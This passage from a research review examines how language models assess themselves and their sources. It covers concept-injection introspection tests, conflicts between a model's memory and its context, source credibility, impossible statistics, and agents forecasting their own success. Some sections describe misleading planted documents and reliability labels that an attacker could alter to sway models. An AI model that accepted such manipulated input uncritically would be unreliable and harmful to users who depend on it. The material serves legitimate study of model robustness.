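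The researchers first gave the models two options, "injected thought" or "nothing". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with very few false alarms on normal trials, but they also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama scored near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen3 mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection.

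Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude did in Lindsey's test. If detection alone measured introspection, this older open model would be much better at introspection than Claude Opus 4.1, so a simpler explanation seems more plausible. Singh and colleagues also point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and grounded in the internal state, but the program would not represent what that state meant.

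Detecting a change can also be easy. In November 2026, Rubin and colleagues injected vectors into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, which is very early, a probe on the activations identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, before the model learned to act as an assistant, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe scored 37.2% even before any training, because a large change leaves traces as information passes through the network. A model can learn to detect such an obvious trace without having access to the rest of its computation.

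The model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so a poor result at one layer doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

### Reports that the input can explain

Another line of research asks models to report activations that nobody has altered. Ji-An and colleagues designed the sentence-labelling task described in the previous section, on which simple classifiers could match models' performance using only the input words. They also reported that models could shift their activations along a chosen direction on request. Singh and colleagues reply that the direction may correspond to a kind of content, such as unethical behaviour, in which case a model could shift its activations just by preparing to write about that content.

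Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied a case closer to judging one's own beliefs. They gave models a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, such as by presenting Rome as the capital of France. From the activations, they calculated how strongly the model represented each answer, Paris and Rome, and sorted each result into one of three levels. The model then had to predict the level from examples. It did so better than chance, which seemed to show that it could detect the strength of its competing beliefs.

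Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the same task but showed it only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting evidence. For the strength of the original belief, the classifier was right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models' own predictions. It also matched or beat the models on the strength of the conflicting belief. Singh and colleagues suggest that it relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

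Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that injecting a vector for the false answer made models report a stronger false belief and a weaker true one. But this could happen without any introspection if models estimate belief strength from the two names and the vector makes one name more prominent.

### What the critics leave open

Zou and colleagues argue that introspection and anomaly detection are not mutually exclusive. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report depends on the change, does not rely on text the model has written, and does more than translate the change directly into words. Singh and colleagues use a stronger definition, which requires the model to represent something about its own state. Even so, they do not treat a model's confusion about the source of a thought as proof that it lacks this ability, since a system could notice a thought without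 knowing where it came from. They conclude that the published experiments do not establish that models have the ability.

The mechanistic studies partly answer the objection by showing that open models do more than turn a concept into a word or lean towards "yes". But a circuit that combines many weak signals of abnormality and then switches off a default "no" is also what we would expect to find in a good anomaly detector.

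Claude remains the strongest candidate for introspection, but researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into it. Singh and colleagues say this prevented them from repeating the original experiment, so nobody outside the company can check whether Claude would also mistake a manipulated prompt for an injection. In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing experiments on many open models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors, including models' trained habit of denying that they have mental states, explain much of the apparent introspection in those models. On this view, researchers with access to the leading models now have to show that those models are different.

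### Which internal patterns a model can report

Anthropic has also studied which of Claude's internal patterns the model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) found that Claude can report patterns in one part of its internal computation, called the J-space, better than patterns elsewhere. The work also produced the J-lens, a tool for reading these patterns.

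The title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. It holds that many mental processes run in parallel, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace shared by speech, memory and planning. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, stresses that Anthropic drew an analogy with this theory and did not claim that Claude is conscious.

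If a model can report only some patterns, it could pass an injection test for one concept and fail for another even though its general ability to introspect is unchanged. Macar and colleagues' results fit this idea. In Gemma, the direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones had a correlation of 0.61 with how strongly a concept's vector made the concept's name more likely.

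The same limit could affect self-assessment. Earlier experiments found that probes often identify wrong answers better than a model's stated confidence does, possibly because the probes use some information from outside the part of the network that the model can readily report on.

### Planted concepts and false beliefs

Concept injection is most directly relevant to access, one of the five requirements for self-assessment. It shows that a model's report about itself can depend on an internal state that is not evident from the text. Kumaran and colleagues showed the same for Gemma's confidence ratings by swapping stored activations, though those ratings can still be poor predictors of whether an answer is right.

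A false belief also differs from a planted concept, which is detectable because it does not belong in the context. If the museum agent learned the wrong opening year in training, recalling "1962" is its normal response, so there is no disturbance in its activations for an anomaly detector to pick up. Even a perfect report of the agent's internal state would show only that it strongly associates the museum with 1962. Checking whether that year is correct would still require outside evidence.

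The two abilities may be linked. Macar and colleagues found that the direction separating detected concepts from undetected ones favoured words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. They suggest that it represents something like confidence. However, they derived it from vectors for single concepts and did not test whether it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

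Even for planted concepts, a model's denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of injections with no false alarms. If it reports nothing unusual, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

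## Judging documents and sources

Suppose a model, relying on memory, gives a yes-or-no claim an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1. It then reads a source that contradicts the claim and is right 90% of the time. Such a source contradicts false claims nine times as often as true ones, so the odds become 4 to 9 and the probability falls to 31%. If a second, independent source of the same quality also contradicts the claim, the odds become 4 to 81, or about 5%. If the second source only copied the first, the probability stays at 31%.

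For independent sources that deny the claim, the general rule is:

odds after reading = odds from memory × (1 − r₁)/r₁ × (1 − r₂)/r₂ × …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the sources' chances of being right. The model therefore has to estimate its own reliability, the reliability of each source, and how much the sources depend on one another. A model that rates its memory 98% reliable when the correct figure is 80% will still give the claim a probability of 84% after reading the first source. A model that estimates a 50% chance that the second source copied the first should end up at about 20% after reading both.

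In most experiments, models too easily abandon their own answers when a document contradicts them, even though many models are overconfident in answers from memory.

### When a document contradicts memory

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow their memory or a document when the two conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name.

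Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. With each question, the model saw one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model first gave its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

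| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

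The instruction mattered far more than how well known the subject was. Claude and GPT-5.5 could keep their own answers when told to, but by default they accepted almost any plain assertion. DeepSeek's figures after it had answered are low partly because about a quarter of its replies hedged and gave neither answer.

A model that used its self-knowledge would give up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. Jeripity Venkata tested this in a version of the experiment where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer. Llama gave up 83% of its wrong answers and 57% of its right ones. GPT-5.5 gave up 98% of both, and Claude gave up 95% of its wrong answers and 93% of its right ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude probably had some information about which answers were right, but it barely affected how they treated the document. Every planted sentence was false, so the experiment does not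 show whether the models would accept a true correction more readily than a false one.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models to find what predicts whether a model answers from memory or from a prompt that contradicts it. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often (rank correlation 0.53), partly because some smaller models did not know the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflicting prompt. In 17 of the 31 models, facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Post-training reduced the use of memory by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points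 in one version of Ministral 3.

Details with no bearing on the truth had effects at least as large. When Qwen3 14B was asked to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" rather than answer a question, how often it gave the remembered capital changed by 95 percentage points. Inserting a short text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%, while similar text lowered it by up to 39 points in Ministral 3. A coherent passage supporting the false claim had the most consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to accept it. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

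Inside the network, the answer from memory and the answer from the prompt separate clearly only in the second half of the layers. Earlier work had found attention heads that mostly retrieve memories and others that mostly copy from the prompt, but a later study found that these heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. Researchers can also push a model towards either answer by changing its activations along a few directions. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that this does not prove that an unedited model uses those directions to choose. How authoritative a text sounds affects whether the model follows it, and the paper's experiment swaps activations between authoritative and less authoritative prompts to test whether the model uses that information in choosing.

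### Whether well-connected knowledge resists

A model may be less likely to abandon a correct answer if it also knows many related facts that fit with it. Xu and colleagues scored each fact by how often a model answered related questions correctly. The score partly predicted which answers Qwen3 would keep after misleading messages from supposed peers, and the same pattern appeared in three other models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3. Before seeing these messages, the models had answered every question correctly in all 30 samples. The messages lowered accuracy by 11% to 19% on the facts with the highest scores and by 23% to 28% on those with the lowest, so related knowledge gives useful but incomplete protection. The gap persisted in larger models.

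Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made misleading documents more harmful to accuracy. When such a document came from a named source, Qwen3's accuracy on its best-connected facts fell by 15% if it answered directly and by 34% if it reasoned first. Asking it to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the loss to 10%. A single peer who gave the right answer also helped considerably, as one dissenter does in the classic experiments on human conformity.

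Xu and colleagues then taught 100 new facts to Qwen2.5 32B and trained it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. When the text was misleading, the model's accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 31% and 33% for models taught the facts in two ordinary ways. But the text in these tests always favoured a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every document would have got a perfect score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also protect false beliefs from correction.

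### Which sources models believe

A fairer test includes sources that deserve belief as well as sources that do not. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built one from 132 news sites and questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The model gives an answer, reads that a named site gives another figure, and answers again. The site's figure is the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. The researchers measured how far the size of the model's change depended on two things. One was the site's reliability, taken from a score that combines several published ratings. The other was the improvement on offer:

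improvement = |first answer − truth| − |site's figure − truth|

The 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed near chance both at moving towards the truth and at giving more weight to reliable sites. Newer and larger models were better only at the first. A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. The design makes the second failure look slightly worse than it is, because the researchers assigned true and false figures to sites regardless of reliability, so ignoring the site did not make a model less accurate.

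Models prefer some sources to others, and some of these preferences are sensible. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content but different named sources, asking which item was better. The models chose the item attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the items were medical papers, but 19% of the time when they were computer vision papers. Other preferences made less sense. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its handle on X. Some models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. Telling models to disregard the source had little effect.

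In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts to separate models' general preferences from their opinions about particular outlets. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a fictional person's nationality, and measured how naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even when neither table had a source and there was no reason to prefer either one.

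Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media sources in three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift from the original preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | All models favoured social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Models still favoured the government |
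| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points | All models favoured social media |

In the odds example, a second independent source matters greatly and a copy does not matter, but these models did nearly the reverse. Printing the same table twice moved them almost as much as adding a second source with its own copy of the table, while adding a second source without reprinting the table hardly moved them. The experiment did not let the models write out their reasoning, and it used older open models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so newer models might do better.

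### Track records and independent evidence

Some newer models distinguish copies from independent evidence when the text explains where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed about something such as a delivery's location. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. If the records are taken at face value and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 7 to 1 in favor of the source with the better record, so a model should always change its choice after the swap.

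The table compares how often each model could identify the better record with how far the swap changed its choices. The last column, from a related test, shows how much choices changed when reports came from separate original evidence instead of shared evidence.

| Model | Identified better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
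| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

Every model in the table could identify which source had done better, but Qwen3.8 did not use this information. This resembles the failure of control described at the start of the report, except that the unused judgment is about a source rather than the model itself. The ability to identify records was also more limited than it looks. Qwen3.5 27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time, but it gave both exact scores correctly only 55% of the time and never identified two equal records as equal.

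Despite its 0.7, GPT-6 Sol sometimes takes independence into account. In a simpler comparison, its choices shifted by 42 points, and GPT-5.4's by 75, depending on whether two speakers relayed the same original observation or separate ones. Qwen3.5 27B changed its choices by 2 points when one report appeared twice, by 6 when a second speaker relayed the same observation, and by 59 when the second speaker had a separate observation. This is close to the correct pattern and very different from how the models that Schuster and colleagues tested behaved. But the same model was also sensitive to irrelevant features. Changing the order of the reports in the text, without changing when the events happened, shifted its choices by 44 points.

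### Impossible statistics

A report's content can give reasons for doubt even when its source seems respectable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice statistics that cannot be right. They ran more than a million trials across Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

Each trial showed the model a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and the model had to give its own estimate. The quantity was customer retention, return on advertising, or the prevalence of a disease. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst in the retention case, supported its estimate. That source's message contained a bare claim, a sound method, the same method with valid statistics, or the same method with impossible statistics. Two other versions used technical jargon that did not suit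 the question.

- **Retention:** the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times wider.
- **Advertising:** the study divided 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to do this, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.0003, but the source reported 0.00003.
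- **Disease:** the source reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which is higher than the accuracy of such measurements allows.

When asked to review the message by itself, every model identified the specific flaw in the retention case at least 95% of the time. In the disease case, five models did so 75% to 97% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. No model exceeded 23% in the advertising case. The models also criticised every valid message under this prompt, so only naming the right flaw is evidence that a model detected it.

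To measure a source's pull in the full thread, Pradhan and Goley calculated:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and a pull of 1 means that it adopted this source's estimate. The researchers focused on threads where the source disagreed with all the others. Adding valid statistics to a sound method increased the source's pull, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose this one 76% to 100% of the time when it gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when it made a bare claim. Unsuitable jargon had little effect on the estimates, so the models did respond to whether the method fitted the question.

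Even when models noticed the problem, they often still trusted the source. In the retention case, their written reasoning questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but they still endorsed the source in about half or more of those trials. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's claim of 49% and far from the other sources' average of about 82%.

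The 74% figure combines three different cases. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the source's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over threads with different patterns of agreement. In the retention case, this share for Opus 4.5 was 60% with the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, so these three models gave the most obviously impossible statistic almost no credit. In the disease case, the source's share for Opus was 74% with the method alone and 84% with impossible statistics, although Opus could identify the flaw 96% of the time when asked. This is much stronger evidence that a model can fail to use an ability it has. The advertising case provides little evidence about unused ability, because the models rarely found the flaw even in isolation.

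### What the probes found

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo at the end of the prompt. One probe distinguished suitable methods from unsuitable jargon. When trained on one of three subjects and tested on another, it had an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe meant to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, and a small neural network did no better.

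When the models read the message in isolation, the probes for statistics separated valid from impossible ones much better, with averages of 0.87 and 0.88. These averages also count a probe as successful if it consistently ranks the two kinds backwards. For example, the probe trained on disease data scored every valid retention statistic as less valid than every impossible one. The activations therefore contained information about validity, but not a general signal that the numbers were wrong. When the models read the full thread, the probes performed near chance, though the activations may still have contained this information in a form the probes could not detect.

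The researchers also scrambled Qwen's activations for the words that presented the source's evidence, then restored them one layer at a time. When the source stood alone, these words strongly affected the estimate, in almost the same way whether the statistics were valid or impossible. The words mattered much less when other sources agreed with it. A fabricated report therefore has the most influence when no other source supports it.

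### Asking for the right checks

Pradhan and Goley then tried to prompt the models to use their ability. General advice to think critically had no meaningful effect. Their most demanding prompt was a checklist of the exact tests needed, including the width of confidence intervals and the lowest possible p-values. A user could not write such a checklist without already knowing what was wrong. The table shows how much the source influenced the models without and with the checklist.

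| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

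Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general suspicion instead of selective doubt. Opus and Sonnet fit that description, since they lost much of their trust in valid statistics as well as in impossible ones. Qwen and OLMo trusted both kinds more. But the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. GPT-5.4 came closest to selective doubt, since its gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28 and it lost little trust in valid statistics.

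### Ratings, labels and reminders

Prompts work better when a model has neglected a fact than when it has failed to do a calculation. Zhang and colleagues restated the sources' records and the origin of each report just before the model had to choose. In Qwen3.5 27B, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts in a structured list added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. In Qwen3.6 27B, the effect ended at 65 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, it never exceeded 1 point, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

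Another simple remedy is to ask a model to rate a source before answering. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that instructions of this kind improved some aspects of discernment. They also cite studies in which models reproduced human judgments of source reliability only moderately well, so a model's ratings can be wrong. A single rating for each source would be crude even if it were accurate, because credibility depends on the claim, as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) emphasises. For example, a medical journal deserves more trust on drugs than on computer vision.

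A developer can instead supply the ratings, for example from a service that assesses news outlets. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested how models use such labels by swapping "high" and "low" while leaving the evidence and source names unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions about whether to search further changed as they should. Models that follow labels this closely are also vulnerable to outdated labels or ones an attacker has altered. The paper therefore proposes that labels should affect confidence and searching but not the verdict, and trains models on examples with the labels swapped. This protection is a disadvantage when two sources simply assert opposite things, because reliability may then be the only reason to prefer one.

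Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by 79% when a table from a government source was set against one with no source, while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the government. The method also worked for types of source absent from the training data. It teaches a model to ignore copies, but not to give extra weight to independent sources.

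### Reporting a disagreement

When the evidence does not settle a question, a model should tell the user. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does. The method splits a response into claims and checks each claim against every document separately. The main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second score takes the documents that support or contradict each claim, finds the share that contradict it, and averages that share over all claims. Lower scores are better. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports part of it, so a claim that states both a rule and its exceptions does not raise the score.

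Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B conflicting documents on 100 contested subjects and asked for short reports. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports contradicted at least one document and were supported by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out disagreements reduced the share of such claims only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3. The scoring may explain part of this. A report that attributes one view to one document and the opposite view to another is balanced, but the method can count it as two one-sided claims.

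Showing the model the conflicts worked better than giving it a general warning about them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with ten search results and 86.8% when also told to weigh the evidence. It reached 89.0% when it also saw a list of the conflicts in its first answer and tried again. On the questions with conflicts, it corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Three other models gained 1 to 2.5 percentage points over the version without instructions.

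The method treats all documents as equally reliable. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents repeated the misconception that chewing it is illegal. Asking gpt-oss-20b to first assess the documents' trustworthiness raised its accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

### Learning which text to believe

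All these remedies act after a model has formed its beliefs. Developers could instead teach it during training which text to believe. In ordinary pretraining, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) explains, documents arrive in no particular order and without information about their origin, so a model must learn to distinguish sources mainly by their style. Several groups have trained models with labels such as web domains, but only in small demonstrations without the later training that modern models receive.

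Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that a model can learn to absorb more from some sources than from others. They gave famous people random code names and trained Pythia 2.8B on definitions linking each code name to a person, along with questions and answers about the code names. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

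The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new code names, this time without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of text, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but appeared consistently over 20 runs. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

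The task was artificial, and the researchers did not fully explain the result. On one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one. When 5% of the definitions with the reliable tag were false, the model absorbed those false definitions more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust widely repeated conspiracy theories in the same way, if enough of its training text seemed to confirm them.

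## How well agents predict their own success

An agent that forecasts its success on a long task has to judge actions, many of which it has not yet taken, whereas a model that rates an answer judges text that already exists. Errors also accumulate over the course of a task. If a task takes 20 steps, each step has a 98% chance of being right, and any error ruins the result, the agent will succeed 67% of the time. If it believes each step has a 99% chance, it will forecast 82%, so overconfidence of one percentage point per step becomes 15 points for the whole task.

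Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which makes them more likely to succeed but makes their success harder to forecast. The environment also responds to what the agent does, and a search may return nothing useful or a tool may fail regardless of what the model knows. An agent can forecast its success before starting, to decide whether to take the task; during the work, to decide whether to continue; or afterwards, to decide whether to trust the result.

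### Before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task, without letting it try, and separately had it write the program. They turned reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast. All the Llama, GPT and Claude models they tested overestimated their success rates, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

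*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested self-assessment through choices rather than numerical predictions. Models from several families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose whether to solve or delegate each of 490 mathematics problems. They attempted more problems than they solved, and some attempted nearly all of them. That alone does not prove overconfidence, since a model with a 60% chance of solving each problem might reasonably attempt them all. But a model that attempts almost everything makes little use of any ability to tell which problems it can solve.

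### Whether failure improves decisions

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure within a conversation. They offered a model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model could decline each contract or accept it, gaining $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a faulty one. It could see the earlier offers and results, and they told it in the prompt to treat failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence. The model could solve half the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn an average of $0. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would average $0.50 per contract offered.

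Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and still earned roughly nothing. Every model remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% even at the ninth contract.

The successful models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They earned more mainly by acting on information they already had. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, however good its forecasts are. If it accepts only half, and can solve 70% of those, it averages 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per contract offered.

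Each model mostly accepted contracts when its forecast was above some threshold and declined the rest. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on inflated forecasts. The thresholds were above the break-even point of 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. But a model that had learned to discount its inflated forecasts would behave the same way.

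The researchers also report that the value each model placed on money always rose with its profits, as rationality requires. But their method guarantees this result. If u(w) is the value of a total profit w, and p is the threshold at that point, their equation implies:

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

Each extra dollar is worth a positive multiple of the one before, whatever the threshold, so the evidence that the decisions are rational is that the thresholds are consistent.

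The contracts were also easier to sort than ordinary work, because the researchers drew them from tasks that either every model in the original group had solved or every model had failed. A model could have chosen well with only a general sense of which problems are hard.

### During the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in an existing software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast of its own success after each. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as agents became familiar with a task. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

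The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early on, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they didn't solve slowly caught up. Several discriminated much better when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. Still, only four of the ten models and settings tested were significantly better at judging their finished work than at forecasting after the first tool call.

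Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence instead fell as a run progressed. They gave 100 harder software tasks to GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks required changes averaging 107 lines across four files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success after reading the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a run. Opus's estimates averaged 58%, 37% and 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. The other two models' estimates also fell. The decline was almost the same in successful and failing runs, so it was little help in spotting failures.

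The studies' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work, while Kaddour and colleagues' second agent watched another agent work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion.

Success is also hard to predict in online research, because agents often abandon one line of search for another. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on tasks such as finding obscure facts on the web. Halfway through a run, stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.60 at that point, and neither token probabilities nor combinations of signals did noticeably better. By the end of the run, it had risen to 0.85.

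An agent's confidence in a search that it later drops is only weakly related to whether its final answer is right. On one set of web questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change and reached 0.3 to 0.5 within five steps after it. Some of this rise may occur because the agent is closer to the end of the run. In command-line tasks, where actions alter files and agents change direction less often, the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78.

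Even these halfway figures depend on hindsight, because the researchers could identify the midpoint only after the run had ended. A working agent does not know how many steps remain.

### Why seeing the finished work might not help

Kaddour and colleagues' second agent also made forecasts before the work, when it could read the project but not run or change code, and afterward, when it could inspect the proposed change. For a third kind of forecast, the researchers prompted it to search the finished work for bugs before giving a probability.

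| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

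For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, but none of the differences is statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's forecast before the work is 0.50 to 0.75. A firmer conclusion is that seeing the finished work did not greatly improve the models' predictions.

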